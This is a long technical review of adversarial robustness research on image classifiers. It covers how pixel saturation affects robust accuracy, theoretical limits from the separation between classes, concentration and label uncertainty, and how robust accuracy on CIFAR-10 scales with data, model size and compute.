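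With the smoothed digits, by contrast, the network had trouble fitting even the images it trained on. With 8 × 8 smoothing, robust accuracy was 85.3% on training images and 83.1% on test images, so more digits would probably not have helped much. Ding and colleagues checked this by training on 1,000, 3,000, 9,000, 27,000 and all the images of each version. Robust accuracy on the MNIST versions levelled off at about 27,000 images, while on the CIFAR-10 versions it was still rising at the full 50,000.

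Networks also needed more images from rounded CIFAR-10 than from rounded MNIST, although both datasets consist only of 0s and 1s. The content of the classes therefore still matters after rounding, because rounded photographs of animals vary more than rounded digits.

### Brighter and darker photographs

High levels of saturation make images look odd, so Ding and colleagues tried gamma correction, a common way to adjust a photograph's exposure by raising each pixel value to a power γ. Powers below 1 brighten the image and powers above 1 darken it. On CIFAR-10, they used γ values of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.

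Clean accuracy was almost the same on all five versions after ordinary training, but both clean and robust accuracy varied widely after PGD training. Ding and colleagues concluded that the same training method could produce quite different results on two collections of the same scenes taken with different cameras or in different light.

Gamma correction does not turn photographs into black-and-white images, so the number of values near 0 and 1 cannot be the only thing that matters. It stretches some differences between pixel values and compresses others. With γ at 0.6, small differences among dark values of about 0.1 grow by half, and with γ at 1.4 they shrink by almost half. The attacker's budget stays the same, so it becomes smaller relative to the details the attacker has to hide in the first case and larger in the second.

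### Clothes, house numbers and blended images

Ding and colleagues made a similar comparison on Fashion-MNIST. They ran an edge detector on its clothing images, which replaced each shaded garment with thin white outlines on black. They then trained and attacked networks on both versions as they had on MNIST.

| Version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
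| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

Accuracy on the outlines was lower without an attack but 21 points higher under attack. Both versions have the same garments, the same ten classes and 784 pixels per image. But an edge detector also removes fabric texture and shading, which are weak features that an attacker can easily alter. The rise may come as much from losing those features as from making the pixels black and white. Low levels of saturation are better evidence for the effect of pixel values, because they are reversible and keep the weak features, though compressed or stretched.

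SVHN has the same task as MNIST, recognising digits, but its images are photographs of house numbers. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, trained the same large network with the same method on SVHN and CIFAR-10, without extra data. Clean accuracy was 93.98% on SVHN and 85.59% on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, robust accuracy was 58.13% on SVHN and 57.41% on CIFAR-10. House numbers are easier to classify than animals and vehicles when there is no attack, but the attack removes nearly all of that advantage.

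Training on generated images has improved robust accuracy on SVHN somewhat. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 56.83% at 8/255 with ordinary cropping, and 61.09% with generated images and a method that pastes parts of one image into another. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 64.01% with 50 million generated images. This is still about 25 points below the original MNIST result, even though the perturbation budget is about a tenth as large. But SVHN's digits also vary more than MNIST's in typeface and setting, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from pixel values.

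Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, reversed the experiment by keeping the images and changing the task. They enlarged MNIST digits to CIFAR-10's size and averaged each one with a random CIFAR-10 photograph, so each image contained both a digit and an object. For each of three network designs, they trained 20 networks to name the digit and 20 to name the object. They then attacked the networks with FGSM at budgets from 0 to 0.3. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they divided each network's accuracy under attack by its clean accuracy and averaged the result over the range of budgets.

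Kunhardt and colleagues averaged MNIST digits with photographs, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. The digit networks were more robust, except very early in training, so the task matters even when the pixels are the same. But they were less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST, so the images matter too. Both effects are hard to interpret exactly, because averaging halves the digit's contrast, which doubles the attacker's budget relative to that contrast, and a white stroke still stands out more than most details of a photograph. The experiment also used only ordinary training and a weak attack, so the result may not carry over to PGD training.

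### Room to move within the pixel range

Ding and colleagues tested two possible reasons why saturation helps. One is that it leaves the attacker less room, because a value pushed to 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which halves its range. They calculated the volume of the permitted changes around each image. These limits halve the volume the equivalent of 84 times out of a possible 3,072 for the average CIFAR-10 photograph, and 720 times out of 784 for the average MNIST digit. Rounding the photographs' values to 0 or 1 divides the volume by about 2^2,990.

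If this lack of room protected the networks, an attack that could leave the range from 0 to 1 should do much better. Ding and colleagues tested this by letting PGD push values below 0 and above 1, as long as no value moved by more than ε. This barely helped the attack. Robust accuracy stayed at 95.1% on the original MNIST and at 79.4% on CIFAR-10 at level 16, and fell from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10. The largest fall was on rounded MNIST, from 98.1% to 96.1%. That roughly doubled the error under attack, but 2 points is tiny compared with the differences between versions.

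The threshold filters in PGD-trained MNIST networks suggest why. Such a filter outputs zero for a black pixel, and still outputs zero if the attacker lowers the pixel's value below black. On CIFAR-10, the few directions that fool a network may already be available within the valid pixel range.

Work by Paiton and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. They searched for the decision boundary, where a network's prediction changes, around images from both datasets. On MNIST, the boundary was farther away in ℓ2 distance and often outside the valid pixel range. They looked for the six perpendicular directions in which the boundary was closest, then searched along random mixtures of them. For an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the boundary along these mixtures was outside the valid range 90% of the time. On CIFAR-10, in searches that used up to 50 directions, at least 40% of such boundary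 points were inside the range for an ordinary network, and at least 60% for an adversarially trained one.

The closest direction was also less typical on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, changes of length 2 along it fooled an ordinary network on almost every image, but the network still classified 83.5% of images correctly after changes of the same length along the fifth closest direction. On CIFAR-10, changes of length 0.5 along each of the ten closest directions fooled the ordinary network every time.

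The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. An attacker needs only one direction that works. The pixel range can block most random mixtures of directions without blocking the worst direction, and in that case removing the range limit makes the attack no stronger. The networks and norms also differ. Ding and colleagues attacked PGD-trained networks with a limit on how much each pixel could change. The 90% figure comes from an ordinarily trained network and a search in ℓ2 distance, which can change a few pixels by a large amount and so push them to the ends of the range.

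Ding and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the 89.3% and 45.8% figures, because they removed the limit on pixel values and measured robust accuracy. Paiton and colleagues only inferred that the pixel range had made their search difficult. But Ding and colleagues removed the limit only at test time, so their test doesn't show whether the pixel range helps a network during training.

### Distance between classes

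The other possible reason is that saturation moves images of different classes farther apart. To measure this separation, Ding and colleagues first averaged each image's ℓ2 distances to the nearest 10% of images from other classes. Within each class, they then took the mean of the smallest 10% of these averages. Finally, they averaged the results across classes.

This distance rose steadily with saturation on CIFAR-10, and versions with larger distances were generally more robust. One exception was the original MNIST, which had a smaller distance than the version with 2 × 2 smoothing but was slightly more robust.

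To separate the effect of distance from that of the pixel distribution's shape, they reduced the contrast of the original and rounded digits until their distances matched those of the smoothed digits. They did this by replacing each pixel value x with α(x − 0.5) + 0.5 for some α below 1. The table gives robust accuracy after PGD training at three matched distances.

| Distance between classes | Smoothed | Original, reduced contrast | Rounded, reduced contrast |
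|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At the same distance, the rounded digits were 7 to 9 points more robust than the smoothed ones, so average distance cannot account for the effect by itself. The rounded digits in the bottom row had α = 0.79, which puts black at about 0.1 and white at about 0.9. An attack could then move every pixel some way in either direction, yet robust accuracy was as high as before. The rounded digits still had two well-separated pixel values, which is enough for a threshold to work.

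### Whether saturation just weakens the attacker

Saturation enlarges many of the differences between images while the attack budget stays at 8/255, so the attack becomes weaker relative to those differences. Part of the 36-point gain may therefore be the same gain that comes from testing CIFAR-10 at a smaller budget.

Pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, are 0.2 apart in the original photograph. At level 16 they become 0.09 and 0.91, about four times as far apart, so hiding the difference is as hard as it would be in the original with a budget of 2/255. At level 1 they become 0.48 and 0.52, and the attacker can turn both into 0.5. The low robust accuracy at level 1 is consistent with a larger effective budget.

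A rough calculation suggests that this could explain less than half of the gain from saturation. If a photograph's values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, level 16 would increase the typical difference between two of them by a factor of about 1.5. CIFAR-10's values cluster nearer the middle, so the real factor is probably somewhat larger. If it is 2, the effect is equivalent to halving the budget to 4/255. When Tsipras and colleagues halved the budget on the original photographs, robust accuracy rose by about 16 points.

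Clean accuracy also changed in the opposite direction from what this account predicts. In the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, reducing the budget to 2/255 raised clean accuracy after adversarial training by about 10 points, but saturation to level 16 lowered it from 85.4% to 79.9%. This is probably because saturation shrinks the differences between values on the same side of grey. At level 16, values of 0.8 and 1.0 end up only 0.031 apart, and a budget of 8/255 is just enough to turn one into the other. Saturation therefore makes some details easier to attack, even as it makes others harder.

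Robust accuracy also depends on whether the photographs are rounded before or after the attack. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the attacker changed the photograph first and the defence then rounded it. Their adversarially trained network, retrained on rounded images, had 38.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. Ding and colleagues rounded the photographs first and got 79.7% at the same nominal budget, because an attacker who acts after the rounding can no longer push a value across the midpoint of the pixel range. High robust accuracy on saturated photographs therefore does not help defend ordinary ones.

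The matched-distance test only partly answers the objection, because the ℓ2 distance between two images does not determine what an ℓ∞ attacker can do. Two images are 7 apart in ℓ2 distance if 49 pixels differ by 1, or if 196 pixels differ by 0.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can erase every difference of 0.5 by moving each image halfway towards the other, but can reduce a difference of 1 only to 0.4. The smoothed digits may have been less robust because more of their differences were small enough to erase, which would again depend on the budget's size relative to the pixel values.

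Ding and colleagues matched distances only for MNIST. The equivalent test on CIFAR-10 would be to reduce the contrast of saturated photographs until they were no farther apart than the originals, then repeat PGD training at 8/255. For fully rounded photographs, a classifier that thresholds pixels at 0.5 would lose no accuracy as long as black and white stayed more than 16/255 apart, about a sixteenth of full contrast.

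## Whether any classifier could be robust on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget

Networks trained with PGD may do badly on CIFAR-10 because no classifier could do much better at 8/255, or because training fails to find one that could. The robustness limit is the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach on a given data distribution and budget:

max over f of P[ f(x′) = y for every x′ within ε of x ]

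Here x is a random image, y is its label, and f is any rule for labeling images, whether or not a network could represent it or a training method could find it.

No classifier can reach 100% robust accuracy if images from different classes lie too close together. Suppose a photograph of a cat and one of a dog differ by at most 0.05 at every pixel value. The image halfway between them is within 0.025 of both, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 (0.031) can turn either photograph into it. A classifier must give that image a single label, so it fails on at least one of the two photographs.

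If the two photographs differ by 0.07 at even one pixel value, the attacker can move each only 0.031 towards the other there, so no image is within reach of both. A classifier can then classify both correctly under any allowed perturbation. The same is true whenever the photographs differ by more than 2ε at some pixel value. At the standard budgets, 2ε is about 0.063 for CIFAR-10 and 0.6 for MNIST.

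### The closest images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the pairs of images with different labels that were closest in ℓ∞ distance. They compared the training images with one another, then the test images with the training images. They repeated the search after giving every image a random label. The last column of the table divides the distance between the closest training images by 2ε. A ratio below 1 would mean that no classifier could be robust on both images in at least one pair.

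| Dataset and standard budget | Closest training images | Closest test and training images | Closest training images, random labels | First distance ÷ 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 | 3.4 |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 | 1.5 |

Relative to the standard budget, MNIST has less room between classes than CIFAR-10. Its closest digits of different classes would begin to conflict at a budget of about 0.37, not far above the standard 0.3. For CIFAR-10's closest photographs, that point is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the standard budget. (Yang and colleagues took 0.1 as the usual MNIST budget, which makes the margin look larger than it is at 0.3.) If the distance between classes relative to the budget determined robust accuracy, MNIST would have the lower score.

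A single wrong label can ruin this measurement, but only if a correctly labelled image of the same thing lies very close by. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled 1 and 5, so the smallest distance was originally zero. Yang and colleagues got the 0.094 in the table by leaving out three of the 73,257 entries, which covered that image and a very noisy one. They made similar exclusions for a subset of ImageNet but reported none for MNIST or CIFAR-10.

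### A robust classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate against every change of size up to r. This classifier picks the class nearest to the image. A CIFAR-10 cat is at distance 0 from the class of cats and, if the measured separation holds for the whole class, at least 0.212 from every other class. After an attack at 8/255, it is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. For an MNIST digit attacked at 0.3, the corresponding distances are at most 0.3 and at least 0.437.

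This classifier's scores are also smooth. Yang and colleagues divide each distance by r, so moving an image by r changes each score by at most 1. Robustness therefore does not require a function that changes sharply around individual images.

This doesn't contradict the proof by Tsipras and colleagues that high clean accuracy can rule out high robust accuracy. Their proof uses artificial classes that overlap, so it doesn't apply to classes with a gap between them.

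Even when classes overlap, a small budget ε need not move the best boundary very far. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares robust classifiers with the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible when there is no attacker. It covers two-class problems and does not restrict the form of the classifier. The distance between the robust and Bayes classifiers grows at most in proportion to ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. These growth rates do not give a percentage for CIFAR-10.

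A real network can also represent a robust classifier for the known images. Yang and colleagues trained networks of standard design on the test images as well as the training images, which would invalidate an ordinary experiment. Robust accuracy on the test images was 99.99% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and 99.98% for MNIST at 0.1.

A network of the same design, trained with PGD on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, reached 43.5% robust accuracy on the test images, with the usual robust generalisation gap of about 50 points. Yang and colleagues concluded that the methods were at fault and tried adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. With TRADES at its strongest setting, dropout raised robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the robust generalisation gap from 43 points to 26. But most of that narrowing came from lower accuracy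 on the training images. With plain PGD training, dropout didn't raise robust accuracy on test images at all.

### Matching images across classes

The smallest distance only shows whether any conflict exists. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* counts the conflicts and turns them into a minimum error. For two classes with k images each, the method works as follows:

1. Measure the distance from every image in one class to every image in the other.
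2. Mark each pair that is no more than 2ε apart, since an attacker can make the two images identical.
3. Match as many marked pairs as possible, using each image at most once.

Under attack, any classifier makes at least one error on every matched pair, so with m matched pairs among k images of each class, its error rate is at least m/(2k). If 1,000 pairs match among 2,000 images of each class, no classifier can have an error rate below 25%.

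The name comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving an image onto one from the other class is 0 if the two are within 2ε of each other and 1 otherwise. The smaller this minimum total, the harder the classes are to tell apart under attack.

The bound is exact for the images used to compute it. By a classical theorem about matchings, giving up on one suitably chosen image from each matched pair removes every conflict, so some classifier makes exactly m errors, one per pair.

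Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, who devised the method, applied it to 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are cats and horses in CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, the minimum error was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, enough to turn every image grey. On CIFAR-10, it was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the standard budget. They found similar results for other pairs of classes.

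Their ℓ2 results are harder to explain by a limit in the data. Reducing a classifier to guessing took a much larger ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so by this measure, too, the CIFAR-10 classes are better separated. Yet adversarial training stopped converging at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 (1.5) than on MNIST (3.8).

Counting pairs may not be enough when there are more than two classes. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the method with a conflict hypergraph, which records every group of images that an attacker could turn into the same image. A linear program then finds the lowest possible error.

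Suppose an attacker can perturb any two of three images from different classes into the same image, but not all three. A classifier that randomizes its answers can then be right half the time on each, or on 1.5 images on average. If the attacker can perturb all three into the same image, the average cannot exceed 1. The first case never arises for ℓ∞ attacks, because three images that are pairwise within 2ε can always be perturbed into the same image. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are within 2ε at ε = 8/255. The attacker therefore cannot make any images from different classes identical, and the minimum error on the training images is zero for all ten classes together.

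### Separable images and learnable rules

All these results concern images whose labels are already known, but a robust classifier also has to work on new photographs. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the CIFAR-10 labels (the random labels in the table), the closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, twice the distance at which they would conflict. By the same argument, a perfectly robust classifier exists for those random labels, even though nobody could learn anything from them about a new photograph.

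On CIFAR-10, separation at 8/255 mostly reflects how thinly 50,000 photographs are spread among all possible images. The average distance from a training photograph to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random ones. On MNIST with random labels, the closest digits with different labels were 0.231 apart, too close for a budget of 0.3, so the separation of the real digits does depend on the classes.

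None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs was within 0.22 of a training photograph from another class, so very probably fewer than 0.03% of new photographs come within 0.063 of one. But the training photographs are only a sparse sample of their classes, and the classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible photograph in each class, which no one can measure.

Even if the full classes are separated, a robust rule may be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved this with an artificial problem. Each example has large features, each +1 or −1 at random, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a class to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature also gives the class.

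A classifier can label these examples perfectly by using the tiny feature. But an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to use the rule instead. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the proof uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and a learner can only guess the labels for the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, even though a classifier with 100% robust accuracy exists for each rule.

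Prach and Lampert also showed that enough data always solves the problem if pixel values are bounded and a robust classifier exists. In that case, nearest neighbour reaches 99% robust accuracy on average, at half the budget that the existing classifier withstands. The number of training images that guarantees this is

37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d

where δ is the ℓ∞ budget of the existing classifier, d is the number of pixel values and the brackets round up. To guarantee robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, δ has to be 16/255, and the formula gives 37 × 16^3072, a number with about 3,700 digits. Real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, so the true requirement must be much smaller, but the formula shows how little the existence of a robust classifier promises about learning one.

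The theorem does not prove that CIFAR-10 has this problem, because the rule that separates cats from dogs isn't arbitrary. But Prach and Lampert did find the same ingredients in CIFAR-10. When they kept only the directions in which the photographs hardly vary, networks could still classify the images well. A small change can erase all the information in those directions, so they help ordinary classifiers but are useless to robust ones.

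### Errors that an attacker cannot easily reach

Another way to estimate the limit is to start from the errors a classifier makes without an attacker. The images it gets wrong form its error region. An attacker succeeds on any image within ε of this region by moving the image into it, so a classifier with a given clean error is most robust when few other images lie near the region. If most images lie close to even the best-placed region of that size, the data are called concentrated, and no classifier with that much clean error can be robust.

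Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real datasets for error regions with as few images as possible within ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, they found the images with the closest neighbours, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. They treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They adjusted the boxes until this region held the required share of images, then counted how many separate test images lay within ε of it. The next table compares the result with the networks of Mądry and colleagues at a similar clean error.

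| | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Network, clean error | 1.20% | 12.70% |
| Network, error under attack | 10.70% | 52.96% |
| Best region found, clean error | 1.35% | 14.22% |
| Best region found, error under attack | 8.28% | 29.21% |

The network was within 2.4 points of the best region the search found on MNIST, but almost 24 points away on CIFAR-10. Concentration could thus account for most of the error under attack on MNIST, but for little more than half of it on CIFAR-10.

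Even so, the minimum error that concentration forces may be well below 29.21%, which is only the lowest value the search found. The search can miss a region that gives a lower error, but apart from sampling error it cannot underestimate the error for a region it finds.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) soon found better regions by using half-spaces, in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut, such as all photographs whose average brightness is below some value. For data that are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, half-spaces are the best possible regions against ℓ2 attacks. If a half-space holds 5% of such data, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can raise its share to 12.6%, which is the smallest increase possible for a region of that size.

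Half-spaces are also easy to test on real images, because a simple formula gives an image's distance to the flat boundary. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and a clean error of about 5%, Mahloujifar and colleagues had estimated a limit on robust accuracy of about 82%. Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces to raise that estimate to above 93%, which leaves less than 2 points for the attacker to gain. They took this as strong evidence that concentration is not the main cause of low robust accuracy.

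However, no training method produces such a classifier, which has to be right on every image outside the half-space and wrong on every image inside it, including many that are easy to classify. The search doesn't use the labels, so it would return the same limit for CIFAR-10 with its labels shuffled. The distance between the closest photographs has the same weakness.

### Photographs with uncertain labels

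Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, tried to account for the labels, which the earlier method ignored. They first showed why ignoring them is a problem. For two normally distributed classes, the hardest region to reach lies at the far end of one class, well away from the boundary between them, but real classifiers make most of their mistakes near the boundary.

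To find where mistakes are likely in CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs. The label uncertainty of a photograph is

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label)

The uncertainty ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the official label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different label. If 60% of people see a cat in a photograph labelled "cat" and 30% see a dog, the uncertainty is 0.7.

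More than 80% of the test photographs score below 0.1. Zhang and Evans report that about 2% score above 0.7, and also that some 400 score above 1.2 and appear to have the wrong label. These figures conflict, since 2% of the test set is only 200 photographs, but either way a few hundred labels are doubtful.

Networks err more often on photographs with uncertain labels. For the most robust networks on RobustBench at the time, misclassified photographs had an average label uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search but accepted only error regions with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For classifiers with at least 8% clean error, the estimated limit at 8/255 was about 82%, compared with 90% when they ignored the labels. The best network at the time had 66% robust accuracy with about 8% clean error.

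The 82% figure is a more realistic target than 90%, but it is not an upper bound for all classifiers. It applies only to classifiers with a clean error rate of at least 8% whose errors are as ambiguous as those of 2021 networks. Even under these assumptions, the limit may be higher, because the search is a heuristic and can miss better regions.

Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain photographs may explain low robust accuracy better than concentration does, but their figures limit how much these photographs can explain. They let a network with 59.5% robust accuracy decline to answer on the most uncertain 2% of photographs. Its robust accuracy on the rest was 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached if it had failed on every photograph they removed. The network therefore failed on nearly all of the most uncertain photographs, but there are too few of them to change its overall accuracy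 much. Fewer than a fifth of all photographs have an uncertainty score above 0.1, while the network failed on two-fifths. At least half of its failures were therefore on photographs that people label with little disagreement.

### How people classify attacked photographs

Human vision seems to be the simplest proof that a robust classifier exists. Prach and Lampert argue that because human vision is accurate and unaffected by small changes to an image, high robust accuracy must be possible on tasks like CIFAR-10. This argument avoids the problem of finite samples, because people recognise new photographs as well as old ones, but it assumes that an attack at 8/255 never changes what a photograph shows.

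That assumption fails for some photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) had people classify CIFAR-10 photographs after an attack at 8/255. Some of the attacked photographs no longer showed their original class, so people gave them a label that the standard test counts as wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem with MNIST digits at 0.3. The most vulnerable photographs are probably those that people already disagreed about before the attack, since an image that looks halfway between a cat and a dog needs little change to look more like one or the other.

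This finding is compatible with the wide separation between classes, because that separation was measured between real photographs, and an attacked image is usually unlike any of them. An attacked image of a cat can look like a dog to people even if no photograph of a dog in the dataset is close to it in pixel values.

The robustness limit depends on which label counts as correct after an attack changes an image. The concentration studies use the true label of the changed image, so a classifier that always agreed with people would make no errors, even under attack. The standard test keeps the original labels, so the same classifier would be marked wrong on every photograph that the attack had turned into a picture of something else.

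## How far more data, larger networks and more compute have closed the gap

If a robust CIFAR-10 classifier exists but PGD training fails to find it, more data, larger networks and more compute should raise robust accuracy. Researchers have added all three to the original method since 2017. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the MIT group's released network has 44.04% robust accuracy, compared with 73.71% for the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench that uses no extra defence at test time.

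### Larger networks

Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need a larger network than ordinary classification. A simple boundary that separates the images may still cut through the box of permitted changes around many of them, so the network has to be able to learn a more complicated boundary that goes around these boxes.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al.) tested the effect of network size on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a tiny network and training each version separately on ordinary images, FGSM examples and PGD examples. With PGD training, larger networks reached a lower loss on the PGD examples.

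After PGD training, some small networks gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network of that size cannot gain any robustness without losing its accuracy on ordinary images.

Using a larger network did not make up for training with a weak attack. Larger networks trained on ordinary images resisted single-step attacks better than smaller ones did. But networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets overfitted to that predictable attack and had no robustness against PGD.

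On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised robust accuracy by only 2.1 points, but Mądry and colleagues still expected larger networks to improve the result. Readers can check this on RobustBench, which lists several methods with more than one size of WideResNet, a common family of residual networks. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times as wide as in the basic design.

Larger networks raise robust accuracy only slightly when trained on just the original 50,000 images. The LAS-AT method reached 56.26% with a WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% with a WideResNet-70-16. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a WideResNet-34-20 reached 56.82% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14%.

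### Added photographs and generated images

Larger networks help more when they have more images to learn from. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) used an ordinary classifier to predict labels for 500,000 unlabelled photographs, then adversarially trained a network on these and the original 50,000 images. That network has 59.53% robust accuracy on RobustBench.

Researchers then began to make the extra images themselves. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10's training photographs can produce any number of similar pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used fewer, from a newer generator.

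The next table shows RobustBench's figures for three networks, with the smallest on the left. The WideResNet-70-16 has about 266 million parameters, seven times as many as the WideResNet-28-10.

| Images added to the original 50,000 | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | – | – | 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs (2019) | – | 59.53% | – |
| Photographs (2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
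| 1 million generated (2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 or 50 million from a newer generator (2023) | – | 67.31% | 70.69% |

In the 2020 results, which come from a single paper, adding photographs raised the robust accuracy of the same WideResNet-70-16 by 8.7 points. This is the clearest estimate of what the added photographs contribute. The other rows come from papers that also changed the training method, so the differences between them are only a rough guide.

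The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number. Increasing the number of images from 1 million to 100 million raised robust accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. For the WideResNet-28-10, training on 20 million images from the newer generator gave 3.9 points higher robust accuracy than training on 100 million from the older one.

With added images, the larger WideResNet is 2.7 to 3.5 points more robust than the smaller one in every row that has both, though in the last row the larger network also had more images (50 million compared with 20 million). The even larger WideResNet-106-16, trained with 1 million generated images, reached 64.58%, only 0.4 points more than the WideResNet-70-16.

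In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a more controlled experiment. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the training set included 1 million generated images. They fitted a model to predict robust accuracy from these settings, and the most useful predictors were the use of generated images, the choice of loss and the number of parameters.

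Without generated images, robust accuracy depended heavily on whether the researchers trained a network with the standard PGD loss or TRADES, and on whether they averaged its weights over the course of training. Adding generated images to the training data made these choices matter less and the network's size matter more.

### Returns from more compute

Debenedetti and colleagues also measured how the best robust accuracy grew with the amount of computation. They counted floating-point operations, the basic additions and multiplications that a computer performs. Across a hundredfold range, accuracy was roughly proportional to

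(number of operations)^0.01

Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or about 1.023, which would raise a network at 60% to 61.4%. Carbon emissions from training grew almost in proportion to the computation.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because no network in the study was trained on more than 1 million generated images. Extra computation went into larger networks, longer training and more attack steps rather than a steadily growing training set. Prach and Lampert, who measured mathematically provable robustness, also found that more computation on a fixed set of images did not help the way more images did. The gains from data continued when they added 1 million generated images.

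*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports what happens when the network and the training set grow together. Four researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Each network saw nearly every image just once. The Livermore team then fitted the loss on attacked test images with a formula:

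L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. The team estimated A, B, E, α and β from the results.

B and E also depend on how realistic the generated images are. The team measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 for a perfect generator. Its seven sets of images had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. The team fitted the formula using four of these sets, and it also accurately predicted the losses on two others.

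The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. If the images are good, both should grow at about the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the training set about 3.3 times. If the images are poor, more of the computation should go into the network, because adding poor images soon stops helping.

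By this rule, the 70.69% network from 2023 was too large for the number of images it had seen. With the same amount of computation, the Livermore team trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Another of the team's networks reached 71.7% without seeing any of the original photographs during training. (The generators had learned from them.)

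The team then trained a larger network, WideResNet-94-16, on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct. One in eight was an original CIFAR-10 photograph, so each of those photographs appeared many times. The network reached 73.71% robust accuracy after more than 10^21 training operations.

Much of that computation goes into the training attack. A step of ordinary training takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network. Ten steps of PGD add the equivalent of 20 forward passes, and the extra work for TRADES brings the total to 27, nine times as much as an ordinary training step.

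### The predicted ceiling

The loss E, which would remain even with unlimited data and compute, is well above zero. The Livermore team converted the predicted losses into accuracies and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images. This is close to the team's estimate of 90.46% for people, who also misread some of the attacked photographs.

Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times the computation used for the 73.71% network.

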